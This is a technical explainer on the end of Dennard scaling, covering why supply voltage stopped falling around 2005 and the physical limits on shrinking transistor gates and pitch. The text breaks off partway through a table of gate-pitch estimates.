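# The end of Dennard scaling and the physical limits to shrinking transistors

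## How shrinking transistors once gave speed without extra heat

Dennard scaling is a set of design rules for shrinking transistors, the electrical switches that make up computer chips. If every length and voltage in a chip falls by the same factor, the transistors become faster and each gives off less heat, by just enough to keep the heat per square millimetre the same. The rules are named after Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who published them with five colleagues in 1974. For about three decades, they gave chipmakers reason to expect that smaller transistors would also be faster and use less energy. That expectation failed around 2005, when voltage stopped falling. Since then the gate length, once the most informative dimension of a transistor, has nearly stopped shrinking too. How much these two limits hold back computing per dollar, including for AI hardware, depends on the gains that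 shrinking used to bring.

### The switch and its dimensions

The transistor discussed here is the MOSFET (metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistor). It has two terminals, the source and the drain, with a short stretch of silicon called the channel between them. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. With no voltage on the gate, almost no current crosses the channel. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that passes through the insulator and draws charge carriers into the channel, which then begins to conduct.

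The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor counts as switched on. The supply voltage, about 0.7 V in today's leading chips, powers the circuit and is also the voltage a gate receives when the circuit turns the transistor fully on. The supply voltage has to exceed the threshold by a good margin, because the margin determines how much current flows and therefore how quickly one transistor can switch the next.

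Modern logic chips use CMOS, which pairs two complementary types of transistor. In either state of the circuit, one of the pair is off and blocks the path from the power supply to ground. The circuit therefore draws power only while it changes state, apart from leakage, the current that flows through a transistor that is meant to be off.

Gate length is the distance along the channel, from source to drain, that the gate controls. A shorter gate generally makes a faster switch. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, including the contact between them. Gate pitch and metal pitch, which is the spacing of the metal wires above the transistors, together limit how many transistors fit into a given area.

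Neither length matches the number in the name of a manufacturing generation, or node, such as "2 nm". Until the mid-1990s, gate length and half the metal pitch were roughly equal, and the industry named nodes after that common figure, according to Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020). Then chipmakers shrank gates faster than everything else, and the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later the gates lagged behind the names, and Intel's 22 nm node, introduced in 2011, had 26 nm gates. In *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, its 15-year projection of chip technology, the engineering association IEEE still uses a 1994 definition of a node's size, half the pitch of the tightest layer on the chip. By that measure, according to the 2020 edition, the chips that manufacturers called "5 nm" belonged to an 18 nm node. Chips now sold as "2 nm" have gates about 50 nm apart.

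### Where the heat comes from

Every point in a circuit that changes voltage has some capacitance, C, from the gates it drives and the wires that lead to them. To raise that point from ground to the supply voltage, V, the supply delivers a charge of CV, which takes an energy of CV². Half of this energy becomes heat as the capacitance charges. The other half is stored until the circuit discharges the capacitance to ground, and then it becomes heat too. The switching energy for one full cycle of charging and discharging is therefore CV².

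For a whole chip, the power is

P = a × N × C × V² × f + leakage power

where N is the number of transistors, C the average capacitance that each contributes, f the clock frequency, and a the activity, meaning the share of them that go through a full cycle in a given clock tick. Most of a chip is idle at any moment. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, assume an activity of 10% in their model of a logic circuit.

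To illustrate with round numbers, a chip with 100 million transistors of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farad) each, running at 1 V and 3 GHz with 10% activity, would use 30 W before leakage. At 5 V it would use 750 W. Power depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves more power than lowering any other term in the formula by the same proportion.

### The rules of 1974

The scaling rules came out of a memory project at IBM. In 1970 its researchers wanted a chip to fill the gap between slow, cheap magnetic disks and fast, expensive main memory, at a thousandth of a cent per bit. Critchlow, who was Dennard's manager at the time, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that this meant transistors of about 1 µm, when existing ones had channels of about 5 µm. He and Dennard decided to scale down a large transistor whose behaviour they knew well instead of designing a small one from scratch.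 They would keep the electric fields inside it the same, so that it would be no more likely to break down. Dennard and a colleague, Fritz Gaensslen, worked out the theory within days.

An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance. If both shrink by the same factor, the field does not change, and the carriers move at the same speed over a shorter path. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) call this factor κ in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. The regions around the source and drain that are empty of mobile carriers must also shrink, because otherwise they would reach into the channel and weaken the gate's control over it. Increasing the concentration of dopant atoms in the silicon by the factor κ shrinks these regions along with everything else.

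The table lists the rules from the 1974 paper. One column shows a typical generation, in which lengths and voltages fall to 0.7 times their previous values (κ ≈ 1.43).

| Quantity | 1974 rule | One generation |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, widths, insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Doping | κ | 1.43 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Current | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Delay per circuit | 1/κ | 0.7 |
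| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.49 |
| Power density | 1 | 1 |

The team built transistors with insulators 100 nm and 20 nm thick and compared their currents. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the curves nearly coincided, and the threshold voltage had also fallen fivefold. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, since they did not know the channel lengths precisely. Better measurements on larger devices showed carriers moving about 10% less freely in the more heavily doped silicon. The results were good evidence for how individual transistors scale, and the team projected the figures for whole circuits, including the constant power density, from them. Critchlow reports that when Dennard first presented the work in 1972, the mention of a 20 nm insulator drew laughter, because many engineers then thought 100 nm was close to the practical limit.

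Dennard and colleagues also listed the problems that scaling would cause. A wire's cross-section shrinks by a factor of κ² but its length shrinks only by κ, so its resistance rises. A signal takes as long as before to travel down the scaled wire, even though the transistors at either end are faster. The current through each square micrometre of metal also rises. They suggested wider power lines as a partial remedy. They also noted that the current below the threshold voltage does not scale, which at the time worried them mainly for memory chips.

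### One generation at 0.7

Engineers settled on a scaling factor of 0.7 because it roughly halves each transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.

Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls to 0.49 of its previous value and thickness to 0.7, so capacitance falls to 0.7. Voltage also falls to 0.7, so the switching energy, CV², falls to 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.34. The charge each transistor has to move falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, while the current falls only to 0.7. Each switch therefore takes 0.7 of the time, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor is energy per switch times switches per second, so it falls to 0.34 × 1.43, or 0.49. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses about half the power, so the heat from that area stays the same.

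The new chip thus had twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, which gave nearly three times as much switching per second for the same power. The fivefold shrink that IBM had in mind would give 25 times as many circuits running five times as fast. "The cooling problem is essentially unchanged," Dennard and colleagues wrote. In *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, Bohr (2007), an Intel engineer, wrote that their paper became a roadmap for the industry. New generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, then every two years.

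People often confuse Dennard scaling with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, though people now usually state the law as a doubling every two years. The law covers only the number of transistors, not speed, voltage or heat, so a chip can follow it while becoming steadily harder to cool. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules, heat would have stopped the doubling. That is plausible over many decades, but "necessary" is too strong for any shorter period, since transistor counts kept rising through about fifteen years in which chipmakers did not lower the voltage at all.

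### Voltage and power in practice

Early MOSFET chips ran on 10 to 20 V. In the early 1970s their makers moved to 5 V because customers wanted parts that would work with TTL, the widespread bipolar logic chips that used 5 V. The voltage then stayed there for years. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traces 5 V from the 2 µm generation of the early 1980s to the 0.5 µm generation of the mid-1990s. When engineers proposed 3.3 V in the 1980s, Critchlow writes, systems and marketing people resisted because the industry had so much invested in 5 V parts.

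If transistors shrink while the voltage stays fixed, power density rises. Scaling lengths to 0.7 of their previous size reduces switching energy only to 0.7 of its previous value. In the ideal case, the stronger electric field doubles the speed, and power density rises by a factor of 2.9 in one generation. Real transistors gained less speed because carriers in a strong field approach a top speed, but even the ordinary 1.4-fold gain in speed doubles power density.

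Switching to CMOS circuits kept power manageable while chipmakers stayed at 5 V. Chips of the late 1970s used only n-type transistors and drew current even while idle. The last chips of this kind used more than 10 W, and Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a comparable CMOS processor needed about a tenth as much. The switch could cut power only once, though, and by the late 1980s heat was again a problem, as was the damage that strong electric fields do to small transistors. Leading products then moved to 3.3 V, 2.5 V and 1.8 V in quick succession. Horowitz and colleagues find that supply voltage was roughly 10 V per micrometre of feature size from the 0.5 µm generation to the 130 nm one, so over that period it fell in proportion to feature size, as the 1974 rules require.

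Dennard himself, with Cai and Kumar, plotted the electric field in high-performance transistors against gate length, using their own records, and found instead that over many generations voltage had followed roughly the square root of gate length. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the second covers a longer period, including years at 5 V, and uses gate length, which from the mid-1990s shrank faster than the features that gave the nodes their names. A rough check supports the square-root relationship. Between the 5 µm transistor of the 1974 paper, which ran at 12 to 15 V, and the 70 nm gates of the 130 nm node, at about 1.3 V, length fell some 70-fold and voltage about tenfold, close to the square root of 70, which is a little over 8.

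They call this looser practice generalized scaling. Dimensions still shrink by a factor of κ, but the electric field may grow by a factor of ε, so voltage changes by ε/κ instead of 1/κ. If wires and transistors shrink together and speed still rises by κ, power density grows by ε² per generation. Under the square-root trend, ε² equals κ, so each generation voltage falls to 0.84 of its previous value, switching energy falls to 0.49 of its previous value, and power density rises by about 40%. Dennard, Cai and Kumar believe chipmakers settled on this path because it kept performance growing smoothly, whereas cutting threshold voltage faster would have let leakage grow too quickly.

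Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose about 30-fold even while voltage roughly followed the ideal scaling rule, chiefly because of changes designers made to raise performance. Clock frequency doubled with each generation, whereas faster transistors alone would have allowed a 1.4-fold increase. The rest came from better circuits, better choices of transistor size and deeper pipelines, which divide an instruction into shorter steps so that fewer transistors have to switch one after another within a clock cycle.

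The paper gives only loose dates for that 30-fold rise, and faster clocks cannot explain all of it if the period was short. Doubling the clock frequency each generation, instead of raising it 1.4-fold, adds about 40% to power density each time, or a factor of four over the four steps from 0.5 µm to 130 nm. The rest must come from transistors that were larger or switched more often, or from including earlier years, when chips ran at 5 V. Designers could tolerate these increases as long as voltage kept falling. A chip that missed its speed or power target in one generation would probably meet it in the next, using the same design with smaller transistors.

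## Why voltage stopped falling around 2005

To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, chipmakers also had to lower the threshold voltage, and a transistor with a lower threshold leaks more current when it is off. For three decades this leakage was too small to matter much. By about 2005 it accounted for a substantial part of a processor's power, and lowering both voltages again would have increased leakage power by more than it reduced switching power.

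### Why leakage grows so fast

In a transistor that is off, an energy barrier separates the electrons in the source from the channel. Heat gives those electrons a spread of energies, and the share with enough energy to clear a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 K, kT is about 26 millielectronvolts (meV). Each millivolt added to the gate lowers the barrier by at most 1 meV, so the off current changes by at most a factor of e for every 26 mV of gate voltage, or tenfold for every 60 mV (26 × ln 10).

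The subthreshold swing is the change in gate voltage needed to change the off current tenfold. A smaller swing is better, but an ordinary transistor cannot go below 60 mV at room temperature. At 100 °C, a realistic temperature for a busy chip, the minimum is 74 mV. In a flat transistor, the silicon under the channel weakens the gate's effect, which increases the swing. *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling* (Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues, 2004) gives 90 mV as typical of the 180 nm generation. Shrinking the transistor does not lower the minimum, because the minimum is proportional to kT/q, which does not depend on the transistor's size.

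Two generations of Dennard scaling would lower the threshold of a transistor with a 90 mV swing from 0.40 V to 0.28 V and then to 0.196 V. The first step raises leakage by 10^(120/90), or about 22-fold, and the second by 10^(84/90), or about 8.6-fold, for a total of 185-fold. Because the same area holds four times as many transistors at half the voltage, its leakage power rises about 360-fold while its switching power stays constant. Leakage that began at 0.1% of switching power would end at more than a third of it.

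Chipmakers could also have cut the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but that would have made circuits slower. Zhai and colleagues approximate a circuit's delay as proportional to V/(V − Vt)^1.3, where V is the supply voltage and Vt is the threshold voltage. With a threshold of 0.3 V, lowering the supply from 1 V to 0.7 V makes the delay about 45% longer.

Dennard's team had foreseen this leakage in 1974, and chipmakers cut thresholds more slowly than the scaling rules required. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues at Intel, 2007) reports that for many years each generation brought about 30% more drive current and about three times the subthreshold leakage. At a swing of 90 mV per decade, a threefold rise in leakage corresponds to a threshold cut of only 43 mV. Leakage power still rose from about 0.01% of switching power at the 1 µm node to roughly 10% at 100 nm,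 according to figures cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

Borkar (2003), who directed circuit research at Intel, projected in *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law* that leakage would reach hundreds of watts beyond the 90 nm node if Intel and others kept doubling the logic on a chip. Borkar argued that voltage scaling would have to slow or stop once leakage made up about half of total power, and that chips were already approaching that point.

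### The leak through the gate insulator

A second leak appeared at about the same time. To keep control of a shorter channel, the gate needs a larger capacitance per unit area, and for decades chipmakers achieved this by thinning the layer of silicon dioxide beneath the gate. By the 90 nm generation, which entered production in 2003, that layer was 1.2 nm thick, or about five atoms. At that thickness an electron's wave extends through the insulator, so the electron can sometimes cross without the energy normally needed. Bohr and colleagues report that this tunnelling current became noticeable in chips made in 2001 and was about 100 times as large two years later. Chipmakers did not thin the insulator further for the 65 nm generation.

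Intel reduced tunnelling by replacing the silicon dioxide insulator with one that had a higher dielectric constant, k, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4. Capacitance per unit area is proportional to k/t, where t is the insulator's thickness, so an insulator with twice the k can be twice as thick and give the gate the same control. Tunnelling falls steeply as thickness increases. Intel tried a range of oxides and settled on one based on hafnium, which it had to deposit one atomic layer at a time to avoid gaps that trapped charge. Vibrations in the new material slowed the electrons in the channel, so Intel also replaced the silicon gate with a metal one, whose dense electrons screen out the vibrations.

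Intel brought the combination to market in its 45 nm processors in late 2007. It cut gate leakage more than tenfold, so tunnelling through the gate was a limit of one material, which engineers could replace. The thermal leak between source and drain remained. The new transistors had either 25% more drive current at the same subthreshold leakage or less than a fifth of the leakage at the same drive current, but their swing still could not fall below the 60 mV floor.

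### How much leakage is worth having

Lowering the threshold voltage increases leakage but also makes the transistor faster, which lets a designer lower the supply voltage. Accepting some leakage therefore reduces total power. Horowitz and colleagues treat both voltages as results of optimizing this trade-off. Each supply voltage has one best threshold, at which a small gain in speed takes the same extra energy whether it comes from raising the supply or lowering the threshold. They calculated this threshold for a 90 nm inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at 80 °C and 20% activity. The last column below rescales their figures so that the first row is 1.

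| Supply voltage | Best threshold voltage | Energy cost of a little more speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 V | 0.321 V | 1 |
| 0.70 V | 0.189 V | 6 |
| 0.85 V | 0.183 V | 25 |
| 1.00 V | 0.182 V | 61 |

Under Dennard's rules, a circuit with a 1 V supply and a 0.182 V threshold would scale to a 0.7 V supply and a 0.127 V threshold. In the table, however, the best threshold at 0.7 V is slightly higher than at 1 V. Once leakage matters, a designer who lowers the supply has to give up speed.

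Total energy is lowest when leakage is about 30% of active power, a result that Horowitz and colleagues take from Nose and Sakurai. It changes by less than 10% as leakage goes from 20% to 100% of active power. Borkar's ceiling, with leakage at half of total power, is the upper end of that range. Much of the leakage in chips of this period was therefore deliberate, because transistors that leaked less would have needed a higher supply voltage for the same speed and used more power in total. The best threshold voltage also depends on how busy the circuit is. Horowitz and colleagues find that it is about 160 mV higher for a circuit that works only 1% of the time and cannot cut its power while idle.

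Dennard, Cai and Kumar, at IBM, reached the same conclusion. At the 90 nm node, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 V, threshold voltages in fast chips had reached their best value. Lowering both supply and threshold voltages in the next generation would have raised total power for the same performance. They also describe a tenfold spread in leakage between nominally identical chips, caused by manufacturing and equivalent to about 100 mV of threshold voltage. Designers had to allow for both the leakiest and the slowest chips, which roughly doubled the energy per operation in the researchers' model.

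They then worked out what happens if dimensions keep shrinking while voltage stays constant. The table compares one generation under these rules with one under the 1974 rules.

| Quantity | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage constant |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per operation | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Power per circuit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power density | 1 | 2 |

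Power density doubles, as it would have at a fixed 5 V. The current density in the wires also doubles, which wears them out faster. Dennard, Cai and Kumar suggested accepting a smaller increase in speed and lowering the voltage modestly. They estimated that a chip at the 32 nm generation could then hold four times as many processors as one at 65 nm, each 32% faster, for the same total power. Throughput would rise about 5 times over the two generations, compared with 8 times under the original rules. The estimate assumed that manufacturers would bring the variation in threshold voltages under control.

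### Many slower cores

Burt (2004), in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*, reported on 7 May that Intel was cancelling Tejas, the next Pentium 4, due in 2005, and bringing forward chips with two processor cores. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency processors at 90 nm. An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering and manufacturing difficulties had played no part, and that moving to two cores sooner made more business sense. Both accounts may be right, because a chip that can be built may still run too hot to be a good product.

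Two slow cores can do the work of one fast core for less energy, because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. By the delay formula above, a circuit with a 0.3 V threshold needs only about 0.57 V to run at half the speed it reaches at 1 V, and its switching energy falls by about two-thirds. Designers also stopped adding complicated circuits to gain speed. Borkar cites a rule of thumb that doubling the logic in one processor makes it only 40% faster, while two smaller processors can do 70 to 80% more work than one. Intel's Centrino laptop processor, at 1.6 to 1.7 GHz and 22 W, already matched the performance of a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 that used 60 to 70 W. To benefit from multiple cores, however, software must divide its work among them, and many programs cannot do so well.

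Clock speeds have risen little since about 2005. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) gives a range of 1 to 6 GHz for processors, and the fastest chips sold today run at about 6 GHz. If clock speeds had kept doubling with each generation, they would have passed 50 GHz within about a decade. Core counts have grown instead, to more than a hundred in large server processors.

### The dark silicon forecast

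Adding cores uses more power too, unless the energy per operation falls as fast as the number of transistors rises. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) forecast how much of a chip would have to stay switched off, or dark. They fitted the best trade-offs between speed, power and area to data from real processors, scaled them with the industry's 2010 roadmap, and searched for the best multicore design within a fixed area and power budget. They predicted that 21% of the chip would be dark at the 22 nm node and more than half at 8 nm. Performance on a standard set of parallel programs would rise only 7.9-fold by 2024, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every generation.

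The forecast depended heavily on clock speed. The roadmap projected that circuits at 8 nm would run 3.85 times as fast as at 45 nm, which would take a 3 GHz processor to nearly 12 GHz. It also projected that each core would use 12% as much power, so a chip with 32 times as many cores would need 3.8 times the power of the original. At a constant clock speed, however, the roadmap's voltage and capacitance figures imply that the chip with 32 times as many cores would need about the same power as the original. Under the study's more conservative figures, it would still need more than five times as much power at that same clock speed.

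Designers mostly accepted slower clocks so that they could keep more of the chip in use. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 GHz. It uses 700 W, whereas the fastest processor in the 2011 study's core model had a limit of 130 W, so the study's assumption of a fixed power budget also failed. Chips do have idle parts. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) explains that when voltage falls more slowly than transistor dimensions, power density stays constant only if a smaller share of transistors switches at any moment. Chips therefore stop the clock in idle blocks or disconnect them from the power supply. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) describes how designers fill the spare area with accelerators, circuits built for one kind of task that stay off until a program needs them. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling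 and Management* (2025) also counts cores running at a lower frequency as dark silicon. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues described a real constraint, but leaving large areas permanently dark was only one possible response to it.

A steady power density is poor evidence that Dennard scaling survived. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) finds that power per square millimetre in graphics processors stayed within a narrow range at most nodes but jumped at 7 nm, a result based on only eight chips. It concludes that Dennard scaling had broadly held until then. But cooling limits how much heat a chip can give off, so designers choose clocks and activity to stay below that limit whether or not the transistors follow Dennard scaling.

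### FinFETs and nanosheets

Later transistors leak less because the gate surrounds more of the channel. In a FinFET, which Intel introduced with its 22 nm node, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a nanosheet transistor, used in the newest chips, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate. This gives the gate more influence over the barrier at the source and the drain less, which brings the swing closer to 60 mV.

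Ho and colleagues use the H100's transistor count to show how much power leakage could waste. If each of its 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nA at 0.65 V, as some flat ones do, the chip would waste 520 W. With a published FinFET figure of about 0.2 pA each, the total is 0.01 W. The FinFET figure shows how little such a transistor can leak, but it comes from a design for ultra-low-power uses. Designers of fast chips accept far more leakage to gain speed, so 0.01 W is not an estimate for a real H100. Even so, forecasts from the early 2000s that leakage would dominate processor power by the end of the decade proved wrong, because they assumed that threshold voltages would keep falling and chipmakers stopped lowering them.

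If the swing falls from 90 to 65 mV, a threshold of 0.29 V gives the same leakage as 0.40 V did before, and the supply voltage can fall by a similar amount. This gain can't be repeated, because the swing can then fall by at most another 5 mV. As a result, supply voltages have fallen only from a little over 1 V at the 90 nm node to about 0.7 V now. The 1974 scaling rules would have taken them below 0.1 V over the same period.

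### How low the voltage could go

Logic needs each circuit to restore the signal it receives, so that errors do not build up along a chain. Swanson and Meindl showed in 1972 that an inverter can do this only above a minimum supply voltage, which Zhai and colleagues write as

V_min = 2(kT/q) × ln(1 + S/(ln 10 × kT/q))

where S is the subthreshold swing. For the ideal swing of 60 mV the fraction equals 1, and the minimum is 2 × 26 mV × ln 2, or 36 mV. For a swing of 90 mV it is 48 mV. Ho and colleagues appear to have left out the logarithm when printing the formula, which would make the ideal minimum about 104 mV. They quote the correct 36 mV in the text, so the slip does not affect their results.

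At 36 mV a transistor that is on carries only about four times the current of one that is off, and small differences between transistors would swamp the signal. Such a circuit would also waste energy. Below the threshold, on current falls exponentially with voltage, so each operation takes exponentially longer and the whole circuit leaks for all that time. In the model of Zhai and colleagues, energy per operation is proportional to

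V² × (1 + u × e^(−V/(m × kT/q)))

where m is the swing divided by 60 mV and u grows with the number of gates that leak for each one that switches. For a chain of 50 inverters u is about 105, and the energy is lowest at 0.2 V, as their circuit simulations confirmed. Less active circuits have a higher optimum. The optimum can never be lower than 3m × kT/q, which is about 0.12 V at a swing of 90 mV, and changing the threshold does not help, because leakage and delay change in opposite directions and cancel.

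*A 180-mV Subthreshold FFT Processor Using a Minimum Energy Design Methodology* (Wang and Chandrakasan, 2005) demonstrated a signal processor that worked at 180 mV, for uses such as wireless sensors where speed hardly matters. A fast chip can't run at such a low voltage because its transistors would carry too little current. With a threshold of 0.4 V and a swing of 90 mV per tenfold change in current, a transistor on a 0.2 V supply carries, when on, about 1/170 of the current it carries at its threshold.

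Ho and colleagues cite an estimate by Datta, Chakraborty and Radosavljevic that fast logic needs a practical minimum of about 0.5 V, with 0.2 V to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 V to drive enough current. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 V to 0.5 V would halve the switching energy. Lowering it to 0.2 V would cut the energy twelvefold, but few applications could tolerate the loss of speed.

### Cooling and steeper switches

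The 60 mV floor is proportional to absolute temperature, so a colder chip can have a lower threshold for the same leakage. At −50 °C the floor is 44 mV. In a test reported by Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 65 nm circuits adjusted for that temperature used 0.4 times the energy of ordinary circuits at 100 °C and were no slower. Refrigeration uses up part of this saving. An ideal refrigerator in a 27 °C room needs about 0.35 J to remove each joule of heat at −50 °C, which raises the total to 0.54 times the energy of the ordinary circuits. A refrigerator that needs three times the ideal energy raises it to 0.8. At −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the ideal figure is 2.9 J per joule, so cooling saves energy overall only if the chip itself uses less than about a quarter of its former energy. Cooling allows lower voltages but requires extra energy and equipment, and so far only a few mainframes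 and other specialized machines have used it.

Other devices could switch more steeply at room temperature. In a tunnel transistor, electrons enter the channel by tunnelling through a barrier, which excludes the most energetic ones that leak over the top in an ordinary transistor. However, tunnel transistors carry little current when on. Negative-capacitance transistors have a ferroelectric layer in the gate insulator that is meant to amplify the gate voltage, so that the barrier moves by more than 1 mV for each millivolt applied to the gate. Experimental devices of both kinds have shown swings below 60 mV, often only over a narrow range of current. By Datta's breakdown, halving the swing would lower the 0.5 V minimum by 0.1 V and cut switching energy by about a third, as long as the device still delivered enough current. As of 2026, neither kind has replaced the ordinary MOSFET in leading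 logic chips.

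## How short a gate can be, and what the roadmaps project

Even with the voltage nearly fixed, chipmakers kept shrinking transistors because smaller ones had less capacitance and took up less room. But gates have shrunk far more slowly than before. Intel's 22 nm node had 26 nm gates in 2011. If gate length had shrunk by 30% every two years since then, it would have reached about 2 nm by 2025. The IEEE's roadmap, the IRDS, instead gives 14 nm for 2025 and 12 nm for both 2031 and 2037. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (Knobloch, Smets and colleagues, 2025) reproduces these roadmap figures.

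### How far the drain's field reaches

The voltage on the drain pulls down the energy barrier that keeps a transistor off, with an influence that falls roughly exponentially with distance. Engineers use λ for the distance over which it falls by a factor of e. For a transistor with a single gate, *Enhancing Gate Control and Mitigating Short Channel Effects* (2025) gives λ as the square root of channel thickness times insulator thickness times the ratio of their permittivities. That ratio is 3 for silicon and silicon dioxide. Gates on more sides shorten λ, and a common approximation divides by their number, n:

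λ = √(3 × channel thickness × insulator thickness / n)

With a 5 nm channel, an insulator equivalent to 1 nm of silicon dioxide and a gate on all four sides, λ is 1.9 nm.

The top of the barrier lies near the middle of the gate, half a gate length from the drain. If the gate is 6λ long, about e⁻³, or 5%, of the drain voltage reaches that point. At 0.7 V, this lowers the barrier by 35 meV, which raises leakage about 3.5-fold at a swing of 65 mV per decade. If the gate is only 3λ long, 22% of the voltage reaches the top of the barrier and leakage rises about 250-fold. A reasonable minimum gate length is therefore 6λ, which is just under 12 nm here.

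This is only a rule of thumb. The gate controls a wide, thin sheet almost entirely from above and below, and with n = 2 the rule gives 16 nm. Better evidence for 12 nm comes from simulations by Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues at the Belgian chip research institute imec, in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node* (2026). In them, with leakage held constant, a silicon sheet 4.5 nm thick carried enough current for logic down to a gate length of about 12 nm. A single layer of molybdenum disulphide, 0.7 nm thick, did so down to about 4 nm.

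Scaling the 12 nm result by the square root of thickness gives 4.7 nm for the thinner channel, so the formula gets the trend about right. The close match may be partly luck, because the two materials differ in other ways and *Scaling Theory of Two-Dimensional Field Effect Transistors* (2021) finds that the formula understates λ in very thin channels.

The 12 nm limit thus applies to silicon channels about 5 nm thick, and a much shorter gate needs a thinner channel. A thinner insulator would help only a little. The IRDS target beyond 2030 is an electrical thickness of 0.9 nm, and going from 1 nm to 0.9 nm shortens λ by 5%.

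### Tunnelling from source to drain

Electrons can also tunnel through the barrier instead of going over it. The probability of tunnelling is roughly e^(−2κL), where L is the length of the barrier and κ = √(2 m* E)/ħ. E is the barrier's height, m* the electron's effective mass in the channel and ħ the reduced Planck constant. For a barrier of 0.3 eV and an effective mass 0.2 times that of a free electron, 2κ is 2.5 per nanometre, so each nanometre added to the barrier cuts the probability about 12-fold.

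The share of electrons with enough thermal energy to clear the same barrier is e^(−0.3/0.026), or about e^(−11.6). The two exponents match at a length of 4.6 nm. At 12 nm, tunnelling is about a hundred million times weaker than the thermal leak. *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* (2020) likewise finds that nearly all the off current at that length flows over the barrier. Electrons with a lower effective mass carry current better but also tunnel more, and halving the mass moves the crossover from 4.6 nm to 6.5 nm.

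Treating the barrier as a rectangle as long as the gate is a simplification, because the drain's voltage narrows the real barrier. *Fundamental constraints* finds that this narrowing roughly triples an earlier estimate of 1.2 nm for the shortest possible channel. *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors*, a 1997 analysis, put the minimum for silicon memory cells at about 4 nm. All these lengths are well below 12 nm, so weak gate control limits silicon products before tunnelling does.

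### Channels a few atoms thick

Silicon's crystal pattern repeats every 0.54 nm, so a 5 nm sheet is about nine repeats thick and a 3 nm sheet fewer than six. Electrons in such a sheet are always close to a rough surface. Knobloch and colleagues write that in sheets thinner than 3 to 5 nm, surface scattering increases drastically and electrons move less freely.

Small errors in thickness also matter more in thinner sheets. Confining an electron to a thin sheet raises its lowest energy, and therefore the threshold voltage, by an amount inversely proportional to the square of the thickness. In the simplest model, thinning the sheet by one unit cell of the crystal raises the threshold by about 4 mV in a 5 nm sheet, 22 mV in a 3 nm sheet and 90 mV in a 2 nm sheet.

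Dopant atoms cause a similar problem. A channel 12 nm long, 20 nm wide and 5 nm thick, doped at a typical 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre, contains about one dopant atom on average, so some transistors would have none and others two or three. Each atom would shift the threshold by roughly 10 mV. Chipmakers therefore leave the channel almost undoped and set the threshold by choosing the gate metal, but stray atoms from the source and drain can still get in.

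Intel has nevertheless built silicon transistors with much shorter gates. Its *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes nanosheet transistors from 2024 with gates as short as 6 nm and reports excellent performance. Xi and colleagues put the thickness of the transistors' channels at about 2 nm. Lammers, who covered the conference where Intel presented the transistors, reports that surface scattering degraded the current in channels thinner than 3 nm. For a 3 nm channel, the formula gives λ = 1.5 nm, so a 6 nm gate is only four times λ.

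A laboratory can show that such a transistor works by making a few good ones, but a large AI chip needs tens of billions with nearly the same threshold voltage. At 2 to 3 nm, a single misplaced layer of atoms can take up much of the allowed variation. The shorter gate also would not have made the chip much denser. According to Semiconductor Digest, Intel's transistors had a gate pitch of 45 nm, close to that of products with gates twice as long.

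### Contacts and wires

Gate pitch is the sum of the gate length, the contact width and the widths of the two insulating spacers that separate the contact from the gates on either side, according to SemiWiki. Estimates of the smallest practical pitch differ mainly in how much room they leave for the contact and spacers. In 2017, Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported that an IRDS white paper put the minimum at 24 nm. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), the roadmap's chapter on logic and memory, raised it to 38 nm. Xi and colleagues estimate 36 nm.

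| Estimate | Gate length | Contact | Two spacers | Gate pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRDS white paper, 2017 | 12 nm | 11 nm | 1 nm | 24 nm |
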